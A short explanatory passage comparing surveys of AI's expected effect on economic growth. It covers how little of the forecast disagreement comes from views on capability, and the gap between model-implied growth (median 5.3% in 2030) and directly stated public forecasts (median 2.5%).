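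Most of the disagreement in the survey is between people who imagine the same AI but expect different economic effects. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a breakdown in which disagreement about AI's capabilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts. Different assumptions about σ, the speed of adoption and the supply of capital are obvious possible causes, though the 5.2% figure doesn't show which of these respondents had in mind.

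Growth forecasts also depend on how a survey puts the question. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. They then used their model to calculate the growth implied by the answers of each of the 3,259 people who completed every item. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, and the middle half of the results ran from about 3% to 10%. In Karger's survey, members of the public forecast growth directly, and their median was 2.5%. The surveys were months apart and used different samples, which may explain some of the gap. But few people who expect AI to do a large share of office work will have calculated what that implies for GDP.
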